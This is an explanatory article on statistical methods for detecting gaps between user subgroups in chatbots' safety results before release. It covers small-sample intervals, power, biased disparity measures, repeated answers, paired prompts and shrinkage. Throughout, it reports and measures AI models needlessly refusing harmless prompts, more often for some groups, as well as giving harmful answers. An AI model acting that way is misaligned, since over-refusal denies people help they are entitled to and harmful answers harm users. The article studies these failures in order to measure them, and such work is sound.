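# Measuring safety performance gaps across user subgroups before deployment

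## What a safety performance gap is

A safety performance gap is a difference between groups of users in how often an AI model needlessly refuses them, how often it gives them harmful answers, or how well it helps them. A chatbot that refuses harmless medical questions more often in one language than in another has such a gap. So does one that answers everybody but gives some groups worse advice. Companies run safety tests before they release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can do well on these tests on average but poorly for a particular group, and the smaller the group, the less its results affect the average.

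Suppose a team is about to release a chatbot whose users will differ in language variety (four kinds), age (three bands) and gender (two), which makes 24 groups. For each group, the team runs 40 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless, such as a question about how to dispose of old painkillers. The model refuses 48 of the 960 requests, or 5%. In one group, say older women who write in Hindi, it refuses 5 of 40, or 12.5%.

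The team would want to know whether the model would still refuse these women two and a half times as often as the average over thousands of questions, or whether the result on those 40 prompts was due to chance. If the gap is real, they would want to know whether it is big enough to delay the release, and whether it comes from the language, the age, the gender or only the combination, since the fix may differ. The 40 harmless prompts also don't show whether the same women get more harmful answers or lower-quality ones.

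Breaking results down in this way is called *disaggregated evaluation*. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo et al., 2021) defines it as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. The paper gives the example of a test set with 90 cases from one group and 10 from another. A system that gets every case right in the large group and every case wrong in the small one scores 90% overall.

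*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a group's true rate and its observed rate. For each group *a*, nobody observes the true rate, μₐ. The observed rate, Zₐ, comes from the nₐ test cases in that group's cell (its share of the test data). For the older women writing in Hindi, nₐ is 40 and Zₐ is 0.125. The observed rate is unbiased, so it would average out at μₐ over many repetitions of the test. In any single test it can differ from μₐ, and the variance of this error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/nₐ. A gap is a difference between groups' true rates, so the team can only estimate it from the observed rates.

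### Three outcomes

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines two of the relevant rates as conditional probabilities. The over-refusal rate is the probability that a model refuses when the prompt is harmless. The harmful-answer rate, which the paper calls harmful compliance, is the probability that the model produces unsafe content when the prompt is harmful. Measuring the second rate requires harmful prompts, so the 960 harmless requests in the example can't be used to estimate it.

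Quality of help is another separate matter. Herlihy and colleagues describe quality-of-service harms, which occur when a system underperforms for a socially salient group of users. Their example is speech recognition, where the measure is the share of words that the software gets wrong. For a chatbot, it could be the share of answers that a judge (the person or model that labels the answers) rates as good.

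Across 21 models with downloadable weights, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful answers. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and answered 0.30% of harmful ones unsafely, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had rates of 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata, a model for Hindi, did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%). Most of these models are small and old, and the comparison is between models, not groups, but something similar can happen between groups. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model's caution towards harmless prompts differed between languages, but its results on harmful prompts were roughly alike across languages, with English slightly the worst.

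The table below extends the running example with invented figures, as if the team had also run 40 harmful requests per group and graded the answers to the harmless ones.

| Group | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Good answers, among harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older women writing in Hindi | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 30 of 35 (86%) |
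| Young men writing in English | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 37 of 39 (95%) |
| Middle-aged women writing in English | 2 of 40 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 26 of 38 (68%) |

Each group is worst off in one column, so "the gap" has no meaning until someone specifies the outcome. The last column can also mislead because its denominator excludes refused requests. If the model tends to refuse harder questions, a group it refuses often will look better served than it is.

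### Differences, ratios and worst groups

The size of a gap can be stated in several ways, even for a single outcome. The older women's refusal rate is 7.5 percentage points higher than the overall rate (a difference) and 2.5 times as high (a ratio). The worst-group value is the older women's rate itself, 12.5%, and doesn't depend on how much lower the other groups' rates are.

Differences and ratios can rank the same systems in opposite orders. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that take images as input, reports how often each model refused to answer questions about a pictured person, by that person's ethnic group. For InternVL2, the rate ran from 0.2% to 0.6%, a ratio of 3 and a difference of 0.4 percentage points. For Qwen2-VL, it ran from 35.4% to 50.8%, a ratio of only 1.4 but a difference of 15.4 percentage points. Most people would worry more about Qwen2-VL, but a rule based on ratios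 would single out InternVL2. Differences can mislead too. Barocas and colleagues describe a system with an error rate of 0.01 for women and 0.1 for non-binary people, where the difference of 0.09 sounds minor even though errors are ten times as likely for non-binary people.

Ratios have two other problems. First, the gap looks larger or smaller depending on whether one reports refusals or answers. The model refuses the older women 2.5 times as often as the average, but it answers them 0.92 times as often (87.5% against 95%), which looks like a very small difference. Second, a ratio is undefined when the comparison group has no refusals. With 40 prompts per group and a true refusal rate of 5%, a group has no refusals about 13% of the time, so roughly three of the 24 groups would have none by chance, and a ratio to the best group, the one with the fewest refusals, would then be undefined.

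The worst-group value avoids both problems, but it doesn't show whether any other group is treated better. This can be useful, because if the team closed its gap by making the model refuse everyone 12.5% of the time, the difference would fall to zero but the worst-group value would not change.

### Users, subjects and personas

The VISTA figures are about the people in the pictures, regardless of who is asking. Much of the published evidence on "demographic bias" in refusals is of this kind, so it doesn't measure a gap between users.

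*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, found higher refusal rates for prompts about transgender people than for prompts about men, and, among religious groups, the highest rates for prompts about Jews and Muslims. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and that Airavata gave harmful answers to 8.99% of hostile prompts about mental disability. Developers' own tests also often focus on the people mentioned in prompts. In July 2026, Anthropic measured demographic bias in Claude Opus 5 with a benchmark of questions such as which of two book-club organizers, one aged 78 and the other 22, was forgetful. That question tests for stereotypes about old people but doesn't measure how the model treats a 78-year-old user.

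Another design assigns the identity to the model instead of to the user or the subject of the request. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) had models take on a sociodemographic persona while labelling texts. It found that false refusals varied with the persona and, for the same persona, with the model. With a Black persona, some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time.

The categories overlap because people ask about themselves. One of the harmless prompts that Llama-3-8B refused in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit came from a writer who said they were proud to be Jewish. If members of a group write about their own community more than others do, a model that too readily refuses prompts about that community will refuse those members more often, so a gap between subjects also produces a gap between users.

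A gap can also appear when a model treats every group the same, if some groups' test sets contain a larger share of harmful prompts. For example, a model might refuse 2% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones, whoever is asking. Its overall refusal rate would then be 10.8% for a group whose test set is one-tenth harmful and 19.6% for a group whose set is one-fifth harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by computing each group's refusal rate separately on harmless and harmful prompts, then weighting both by the same overall mix. The correction moved some groups' rates by as much as 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

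### Why attributes have to be combined

The idea that a combination of attributes can carry its own disadvantage comes from law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) describes a suit by five Black women against General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off workers by seniority. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had been hiring women for years, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim, recommended that the plaintiffs join another race case, and refused to let them combine the two claims. In a second case, *Moore v Hughes Helicopter*, the court did not let the plaintiff represent all women or all Black employees. She was left with statistics on Black women alone, and Crenshaw points out that the sample was so small she could hardly have proved anything with it.

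Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) applied the idea to AI testing in *Gender Shades*. They evaluated three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph, using 1,270 faces of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. They built this set because darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of two existing ones. One of the programs, Face++, had an error rate of 10.0% overall, 21.3% for women, 16.5% for people with darker skin, and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. The rate was about the same for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men (0.7% and 0.8%), but almost six times as high for darker-skinned women as for lighter-skinned women (6.0%). Nobody could have worked this out from the separate figures for gender and skin. *Gender Shades* also points out that a company could have used the aggregate accuracy to argue that its product was ready for the market.

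The chatbot team would have missed its suspicious group in the same way if it had looked at only one attribute at a time. If the other 43 refusals fall evenly across the other 23 groups, the rates are 5.3% for women, 5.7% for older users and 6.0% for people writing in Hindi, none of which would stand out.

Combining attributes produces small groups. In Herlihy and colleagues' test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and six are female, over 80 and Hispanic. Analysts often drop such small groups or fold them into "other", which hides any harm specific to them. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for both single-attribute and intersectional groups.

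### What chance does to a small cell

The 40 prompts are a sample of the harmless questions that older women writing in Hindi might ask, and a different 40 would have given a different count. This variation is called *sampling error*. Its usual measure is the standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of independent cases. At a true rate of 5%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points for a cell of 40 prompts and 0.7 points for all 960. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

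A *confidence interval* expresses sampling error as a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges would contain the true rate in at least 95% of many repeated tests. For 5 refusals in 40, the standard exact procedure gives a range of about 4% to 27%, so the result is compatible with both no gap and a refusal rate five times the average.

Suppose the team decides to raise a concern about any group with five or more refusals. A *false alarm* is a concern about a group whose true rate is no worse than the rest. A group with a true rate of 5% will reach five refusals in about 4.8% of tests. *Statistical power* is the chance that the rule detects a gap that exists. If the model refuses a group 10% of the time, double the average, the rule detects the gap in only 37% of tests. A test that raises no concern would therefore be weak evidence that the model treats a group like everyone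 else. A stricter rule reduces both false alarms and power. At a given false alarm rate, only more or better data can increase power.

With enough data, even a difference too small to matter can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. On 70,000 harmful prompts, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly 99.18% of the time and its predecessor 99.28%. The difference was statistically significant, but reviewers who read the answers saw no meaningful difference in safety.

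### Testing before there are users

Many well-known disaggregated evaluations, including *Gender Shades*, examined products already on sale. A team that tests before release has no users yet, so it has no record of who asked what or how those interactions went, and must recruit people or simulate them.

Barocas and colleagues consider recruiting the most flexible method because evaluators can seek out rare groups and ask people how they identify. It is also the slowest and most expensive, and it burdens members of groups that are often already disadvantaged. Simulation is cheaper and has become routine for other purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes long test conversations in which policy experts specify a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's messages. It is difficult to determine whether a simulated user gives the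 same signals of age, gender or dialect as a real one.

Because the chatbot team simulates its users, it can choose nₐ, for example by writing another 400 prompts for a group it is worried about. Hospital statisticians can't add more Hispanic women over 80 to the diabetes data in this way. The team may need the extra prompts, since 5% is a high refusal rate by late-2026 standards. Anthropic reports an overall rate of 0.34% for Fable 5.1 on its consumer site, pooled across seven languages. At that rate, a cell of 40 would contain no refusals 87% of the time.

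Prompts are easy to generate in bulk. Anthropic generated 140,000, all in English, for its harder tests of Opus 4.6, compared with 6,000 handwritten prompts in its standard set. Validating prompts takes more work, because someone who knows the language has to confirm that a translated question is still harmless and still sounds like something a person would ask. Labeling the answers by hand also takes more work. Al Hasan and Biswas relied on two AI judges for some 14 million labels. The judges' over-refusal figures were highly stable, but their verdicts on harmful answers differed substantially. Adding prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't correct a judge's mistakes. For example, if a judge mistakes a polite Hindi preamble for a refusal, testing ten times as many prompts will make the team more confident in a gap that doesn't exist.

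## Why small groups make gaps hard to see and easy to exaggerate

With 40 prompts per group, the chatbot team can easily miss a real gap. It is also likely to find a large gap somewhere among its 24 groups even if the model treats them all alike.

### What 40 prompts can show

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate takes the observed rate, p̂, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

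p̂ ± 1.96 × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

For 5 refusals in 40 prompts, this gives 2.3% to 22.7%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent cases follow a bell curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the formula for language model tests in general. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) objects that many tests are too small for it. In that paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails if the model refuses nothing, because the standard error is then zero and the interval contains only 0%, even though 40 prompts can't establish that the true rate is zero.

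Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. It contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error computed from p and not from p̂. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For the older women writing in Hindi, the result is about 5.5% to 26%. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats every rate as equally likely gives almost the same range. The overall refusal rate of 5% falls just outside these intervals but inside the wider "exact" one of 4% to 27%. The evidence for a gap is therefore borderline, because the conclusion depends on which formula is used.

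Suppose the team also sends 40 harmful prompts as if from this group and gets no harmful answers. If the true harmful-answer rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 5% when p is 7.2%. The test therefore can't rule out that the model answers one harmful request in 14. By the rule of three, the upper 95% bound on the rate after zero events in n cases is about 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to public safety benchmarks. A clean result on all 520 harmful prompts in the widely used AdvBench puts the upper bound at 0.57%. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 prompts with clean results, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. These figures are for a whole model, so a team that wants the same assurance about each of 24 groups needs that many prompts per group.

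When a group is small enough, a test can't detect some gaps, however large they are. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "resolution limit" in its analysis of programs that accept or reject people. If such a program rejects 90% of people overall, a test can't show that a group with fewer than 35 members is at a disadvantage, even if the program rejects all of them. If a model refuses 5% of prompts overall, the limit applies to groups it refuses less often than average. Showing that kind of gap takes at least 59 prompts, so 40 prompts without a single refusal wouldn't be enough.

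### How many cases it takes

To find out how many cases a test needs, the team has to choose the smallest gap it wants to detect, a false alarm rate and a level of power. For two groups with true rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄, the standard formula for the number of cases in each group is

n = [ z₁ × √( 2p̄(1 − p̄) ) + z₂ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a false alarm rate of 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The table applies the formula to three cases where one group's rate is double the other's. The last row starts from the over-refusal rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1.

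| True rates | Cases per group | Cases for 24 groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% and 10% | about 435 | about 10,400 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,320 | about 55,700 |
| 0.34% and 0.68% | about 6,890 | about 165,000 |

The required sample sizes grow because, when both groups' failure rates fall tenfold, the variance in the numerator of the sample-size formula falls about tenfold but the squared difference in the denominator falls a hundredfold. A safer model therefore needs a bigger test to show that one group has twice the failure rate of another. With 40 prompts per group, a test has only about a 13% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%.

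The team needs fewer prompts if it compares each group with all the others combined rather than with one other group. If the overall rate of 5% were known almost exactly, the team would need only about 185 prompts from a group to detect a true rate of 10% with the same power.

Many published tests are too small even before anyone divides them into groups. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harmful-answer rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model, using a one-sided test with 80% power. The eight test sets in the paper have only 250 to 2,100 prompts each.

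### The largest observed gap overstates the true one

Suppose the model's true refusal rate is 5% for all 24 groups, and each group has its own 40 prompts. The counts will still differ by chance. On average, the highest group will have 5.05 refusals (12.6%) and the lowest 0.04 (0.1%), so the expected spread is about 12.5 percentage points even though the true spread is zero.

The older women's 5 refusals are thus about what we would expect by chance for the worst of 24 equally treated groups. Their interval doesn't reflect this, because it is calculated as if they were the only group tested. The spread is also a poor way to detect real gaps. If one group's true rate were 10% and the rest stayed at 5%, the expected spread would rise only from 12.5 to 13.5 points.

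The same problem affects other ways of summarizing gaps. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six measures that reduce many groups' results to one number: the difference between the highest and lowest rates, their ratio, the largest deviation from the mean, the average deviation from the mean, the variance, and the generalized entropy index, which comes from research on economic inequality. Most were used in the research literature or in software such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In simulations of 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six measures overstated the true disparity on average.

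For the average deviation, this follows from taking absolute values. When a group's true rate equals the mean, an error in either direction makes its measured deviation positive, so the errors don't cancel out. For the variance, Lum and colleagues give the exact size of the bias. If Y is the list of observed rates for K groups, μ the list of true rates, and σₖ the standard error for group k, then

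expected variance of Y = variance of μ + average of σₖ²

The bias grows as groups shrink, which can distort comparisons between attributes. In one example, users are divided into either 15 age groups or 40 language groups. If the same total number of cases is spread evenly, the language groups are smaller, so a model would appear more unequal by language than by age even if the true variation were identical. Similarly, a team that moves from 3 age bands to 24 combined groups should expect to measure a larger disparity from the finer division alone.

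Lum and colleagues' first remedy is to subtract the bias:

corrected variance = variance of Y − average of the estimated σₖ²

If the result is negative, they set it to zero. For a rate, the estimate of σₖ² is Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ. This correction goes back to the statistician William Cochran in 1954, and researchers have long used it when combining the results of many studies.

In the running example, suppose that three groups have no refusals, six have one, seven have two, five have three, two have four, and the older women have five, for a total of 48. The variance of the observed rates is 0.00109 (a standard deviation of 3.3 points), and the average sampling variance is 0.00116. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves slightly less than zero, so chance is enough to account for all the variation between the groups. The estimate of zero is uncertain, though, and a real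 gap in one group out of 24 would add little to the variance. The corrected variance also does not improve the estimate for any particular group. *Shrinkage* (pulling noisy rates towards an overall or predicted value) is meant to do that.

#### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails

The corrected variance needs an interval of its own. A common way to get one is the *bootstrap*: draw new samples at random from the observed data, with replacement, recompute the statistic each time, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Lum and colleagues found that this fails badly here. Each resampled rate contains two layers of chance, one from the original sample and one from the resampling. If a group has n cases and a true rate of μ, the variance of its resampled rate is

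2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

which is almost twice the original sampling variance. For a group of 40 with a true rate of 5%, the standard deviation rises from 3.4 to 4.8 points. The first correction removes only one layer, so the bootstrap results remain too high. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts both, by plugging each resampled rate into this expression and averaging over the groups.

The three versions were tested on simulated data with 100 groups and about 5,000 cases. The groups had either 50 cases each or between 10 and 90. True accuracy was either 80% in every group or evenly spaced from 10% to 90% across the groups. The table shows how often the 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions.

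| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal size, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal size, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal size, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal size, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups were truly equal, the ordinary bootstrap intervals wrongly excluded a variance of zero every time. The double-corrected intervals had coverage above 99%, higher than the intended 95%, partly because a variance can't be negative. When the true variance is zero, an interval can miss it only by being too high.

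Lum and colleagues then applied the method to the Adult income dataset, which has records of 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database. They trained a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and compared its performance across five racial groups and eight age groups. The oldest group made up only 0.1% of the test data, or roughly 15 people. One measure was the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the model identified. With the uncorrected variance, the intervals excluded zero for both race and age, which would suggest a clear disparity. With the double-corrected variance, they included zero, so the data were too limited to establish a disparity, though one may still exist.

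A more recent proposal, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), corrects each group's gap separately. It computes a confidence interval for the gap and counts only the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval. If the interval includes zero, the group is treated as having no gap. In the running example, the older women's observed rate is 7.8 points above that of the other 23 groups combined, and a 95% interval suited to small samples runs from about 0.6 to 21.5 points, so the measure would count about 0.6 points. This protects against exaggeration, but it may record no gap for a group that has a large true gap and few cases. If a release rule used such a measure without requiring a minimum number of cases, a developer could pass by testing fewer cases.

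### Repeated answers are not new cases

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. The team could therefore collect more data by sending each of a group's 40 prompts ten times instead of writing 400 prompts. But ten answers to one prompt have a lot in common, and treating them as ten separate cases makes the interval far too narrow.

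The size of the problem depends on the within-prompt correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. If ρ is 0, repeated answers are as good as new prompts. If it is 1, they add nothing. With m answers to each prompt, the variance is larger than for independent cases by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

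With ten answers per prompt and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the design effect is 5.5, so the 400 answers give about as much information as 73 independent cases. Repeating the 40 prompts any number of times could not raise this above 40/ρ, or 80 cases.

Measured correlations are often higher than 0.5. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. At that median, the team's 400 answers would be worth 52 cases. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, reports a lower correlation of 0.258. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and those 2,400 answers were worth 407 cases.

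Refusals seem to follow a similar pattern. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts in different runs, and the rest got the same verdict every time. Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable, which is true of the verdict on a borderline prompt. For a group's average rate, the bigger limitation is that most prompts are stable, so repeated answers add little. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three answers per prompt are enough for a reasonable estimate of the correlation, so the team could estimate it this way for its own model and prompts.

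Lowering the temperature would make the answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. A lower temperature can change the refusal rate itself, and the team needs to know the rate at the temperature its users will get.

Whether repetition is worthwhile also depends on cost. From a formula by Zhou and colleagues, the most economical number of answers per prompt is

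√( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a prompt / cost of an answer )

If writing and checking a Hindi prompt costs as much as generating and labeling 25 answers, the best number of answers per prompt is five at a correlation of 0.5 and about three at 0.744.

#### Prompts can be near-copies too

The same arithmetic applies when prompts are variations on a few templates, as machine-written prompts often are. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 math problems. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the sets were drawn from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they contained ten variations on each of ten templates. The usual confidence interval was about as wide in both cases, and for the ten-template sets it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

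The correlation between variations of one math template was about 0.74. If the 40 prompts for older women were five rewordings of each of eight questions, with the same correlation, they would give about as much information as ten independent prompts. Correlations for refusals may well differ from those for math, but a team that asks a language model for "40 prompts about medicines" should check how many distinct questions it got.

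Prompts from the same writer can also be alike. If four people (or four simulated users) each wrote ten of the 40 prompts, even a correlation of 0.1 between results on the same writer's prompts would reduce the effective sample size to about 21.

Standard software can adjust for such clusters, and Miller found that doing so tripled the standard error on one reading test. But when there are only a few clusters, the data contain little information about how much they vary. In Qiu's sets of ten templates, resampling whole templates, a common adjustment, gave intervals with only 85% coverage. Qiu raised coverage to at least 93% by estimating the correlation in advance from other questions and widening the usual interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

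Ignoring the correlation also makes Lum and colleagues' correction too small. Suppose all 24 groups have a true refusal rate of 5%, and the team collects ten answers to each of 40 prompts per group, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt. If the team enters 400 as the number of cases, it will subtract less than a fifth of the true sampling variance. On average, the remaining variance will look like a real standard deviation of 2.3 points between groups whose true rates are identical.

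Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has made this mistake. Kaur cites the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The model answered each prompt five times, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one. In nine such reports from AI developers, Kaur found exact counts for only one harmful-answer rate and no information about correlation.

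### Giving every group the same prompts

So far, each group has had its own prompts, so some differences between groups arise because one group happened to get harder questions. The team can remove this source of noise by giving every group the same questions, translated where necessary and with the signals of age and gender changed, and comparing the outcomes question by question.

If A and B are the outcomes for two groups on the same question, the variance of the average difference over n questions is

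( variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B ) / n

The covariance is positive when both groups tend to get refusals on the same questions. The larger the covariance, the more precisely the team can measure the gap between the groups.

*McNemar's test* is the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes with one answer per question. It ignores questions on which the two groups got the same result. Let b be the number of questions the model refused only for the first group, and c the number it refused only for the second. If the model treats the groups alike, each of these b + c questions is equally likely to count toward b or c, like a coin toss. When there are many such questions, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When there are few, the coin-toss probabilities can be computed exactly.

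In the invented figures from the first section, the model refused 5 of 40 harmless requests from older women writing in Hindi and 1 of 40 from young men writing in English. Suppose both groups asked the same 40 questions, and the one refused for the men was also refused for the women. Then four questions were refused only for the women (b = 4) and none only for the men (c = 0). The chance of four coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, so the difference is not significant. The smallest significant result would be six questions refused only for the women and none only for the men, at 3.1%.

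Pairing reduces the number of prompts more in larger tests. To distinguish a 5% refusal rate from a 10% rate with 80% power, the team needed about 435 separate prompts per group. If the model refuses both groups on 4% of prompts, only the first group on 6%, and only the second on 1%, about 218 prompts given to both groups are enough. The reduction would be smaller if refusals in one language were only weakly related to refusals in another.

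Pairing also makes repeated answers more useful. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared two models on 164 programming problems. With separate analyses and one answer per problem, a difference had to reach about 11 points to be significant. Pairing alone reduced this to 8 points, as did averaging over many answers alone. Using both reduced it to between 2 and 4. Repetition helps less without pairing because most of the uncertainty in a single model's score comes from the choice of questions. This is why Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for such a score by at most 23%. Pairing cancels much of the uncertainty from the choice of questions, leaving mostly the randomness of the answers, which repetition reduces. Wang compared models, not user groups, but the same reasoning should apply to one model answering the same questions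 for two groups.

With several answers per question, McNemar's test no longer applies directly. The team can instead compute each group's refusal rate on each question and analyze the differences. It can also shuffle the group labels within each question thousands of times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one. *Who Gets Named* uses such a test to compare models that answered the same prompts. It also warns against applying the ordinary design effect to this comparison, because sharing prompts makes the comparison more precise, not less.

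If all 24 groups share the same 40 questions, the test's 960 answers cover only 40 questions instead of 960. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the 960 answers give about as much information about the overall refusal rate as 77 independent ones. The gap is also measured on only those 40 questions and might be different on another 40. Adding more shared questions helps with both problems, but someone has to check each new question in all four language varieties.

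## Estimating a small group's rate with help from related groups

The observed refusal rate for older women writing in Hindi is based only on their own 40 prompts. The other 920 prompts are also relevant, because five other groups write in Hindi, seven others are older and eleven others are women. If the model rarely refuses any of these groups, a true rate of 12.5% for the older women is less plausible. Combining a group's results with those of related groups usually gives a more accurate estimate, but it can hide a group that the model treats much worse than the related ones.

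### Trading variance for bias

A common measure of an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true rate over many repetitions of the test. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the true rate and the average estimate over those repetitions. Variance measures how much the estimate changes from one repetition to the next.

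Suppose the 24 groups' true refusal rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The observed rates are unbiased, but with 40 prompts per group they are typically off by 3.4 points. The team could instead assign the overall rate of 5% to every group. That estimate would barely change if the test were repeated, but it is biased for any group whose true rate isn't 5%. It is still more accurate than the observed rates, because the true rates are typically only 2 points from the average. A suitable weighted average of a group's observed rate and the overall rate is more accurate than either, as the table shows.

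| Estimate for each group | Typical error with 40 prompts | Typical error with 400 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed rate | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Overall rate (5%) | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Best mixture | 1.7 points | 1.0 points |

### The empirical Bayes formula

The mixture is a form of shrinkage. To find the right proportions, the *empirical Bayes* method assumes that the groups' true rates follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. It also assumes that each observed rate Zₐ follows a bell curve around the group's true rate, with sampling variance σₐ². The best estimate is then

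m + w × (Zₐ − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σₐ²)

The weight w is the share of the group's observed deviation that the estimate keeps. For the older women, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The sampling variance is 0.05 × 0.95 / 40, or about 0.0012.
2. The variance of the true rates is 0.02², or 0.0004.
3. The weight is 0.0004 / 0.0016, or about 0.25.
4. The observed rate is 7.5 points above average, and a quarter of that is 1.9 points, so the estimate is 6.9%.

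With 50 refusals in 400 prompts, the observed rate would be the same but the sampling variance would be a tenth as large. The weight would rise to 0.77 and the estimate to 10.8%.

Step 1 uses the overall refusal rate because a group with no refusals would otherwise have an estimated variance of zero, so the formula would not shrink its rate. Herlihy and colleagues likewise estimate one variance from all groups and divide it by each group's number of cases.

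If the assumptions hold, shrinkage also corrects the exaggeration that comes from picking out the worst of 24 groups. Groups with a shrunken estimate of 6.9% will have true rates that average 6.9%, even if the team looks only at the highest estimates.

### How much to shrink

The standard deviation of 2 points was an assumption. The method is called "empirical" because it normally estimates m and τ from the test data. It uses the corrected variance (the observed variance minus the variance expected from chance) as τ². For the 24 counts in the previous section, the corrected variance was zero, so w is zero and every group gets an estimate of 5%.

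But if τ were 2 points, a test of this size would still give an estimate of zero roughly one time in five, and the counts are compatible with any τ up to about 3 points. The next table shows how much the value of τ matters for a group with an observed rate of 12.5%.

| Assumed standard deviation of true rates | Estimate with 40 prompts | Estimate with 400 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 5.0% | 5.0% |
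| 1 point | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| 2 points | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| 3 points | 8.2% | 11.6% |

The team could estimate τ better using larger tests of similar models. It could also use a fully Bayesian model, which gives τ its own probability distribution and averages over its possible values.

An older result supports shrinkage without assuming anything about how the true rates vary. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that for three or more averages with bell-curve errors, some other estimate always has a lower total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. Stein and Willard James published a formula for such an estimate in 1961. In the version that Herlihy and colleagues use, the weight is

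w = 1 − (K − 3)σ² / Σ nₐ(Zₐ − m)²

or zero if this is negative. K is the number of groups and σ² is the variance of a single answer, which is 0.0475 at a refusal rate of 5%. The sum in the denominator grows as the observed rates spread out, so the formula shrinks less when the groups look more different. For the 24 counts, the numerator is 21 × 0.0475, or 0.9975, and the sum is 1.00. The weight is therefore almost zero, and James–Stein agrees with empirical Bayes that the counts give no reason to separate the groups.

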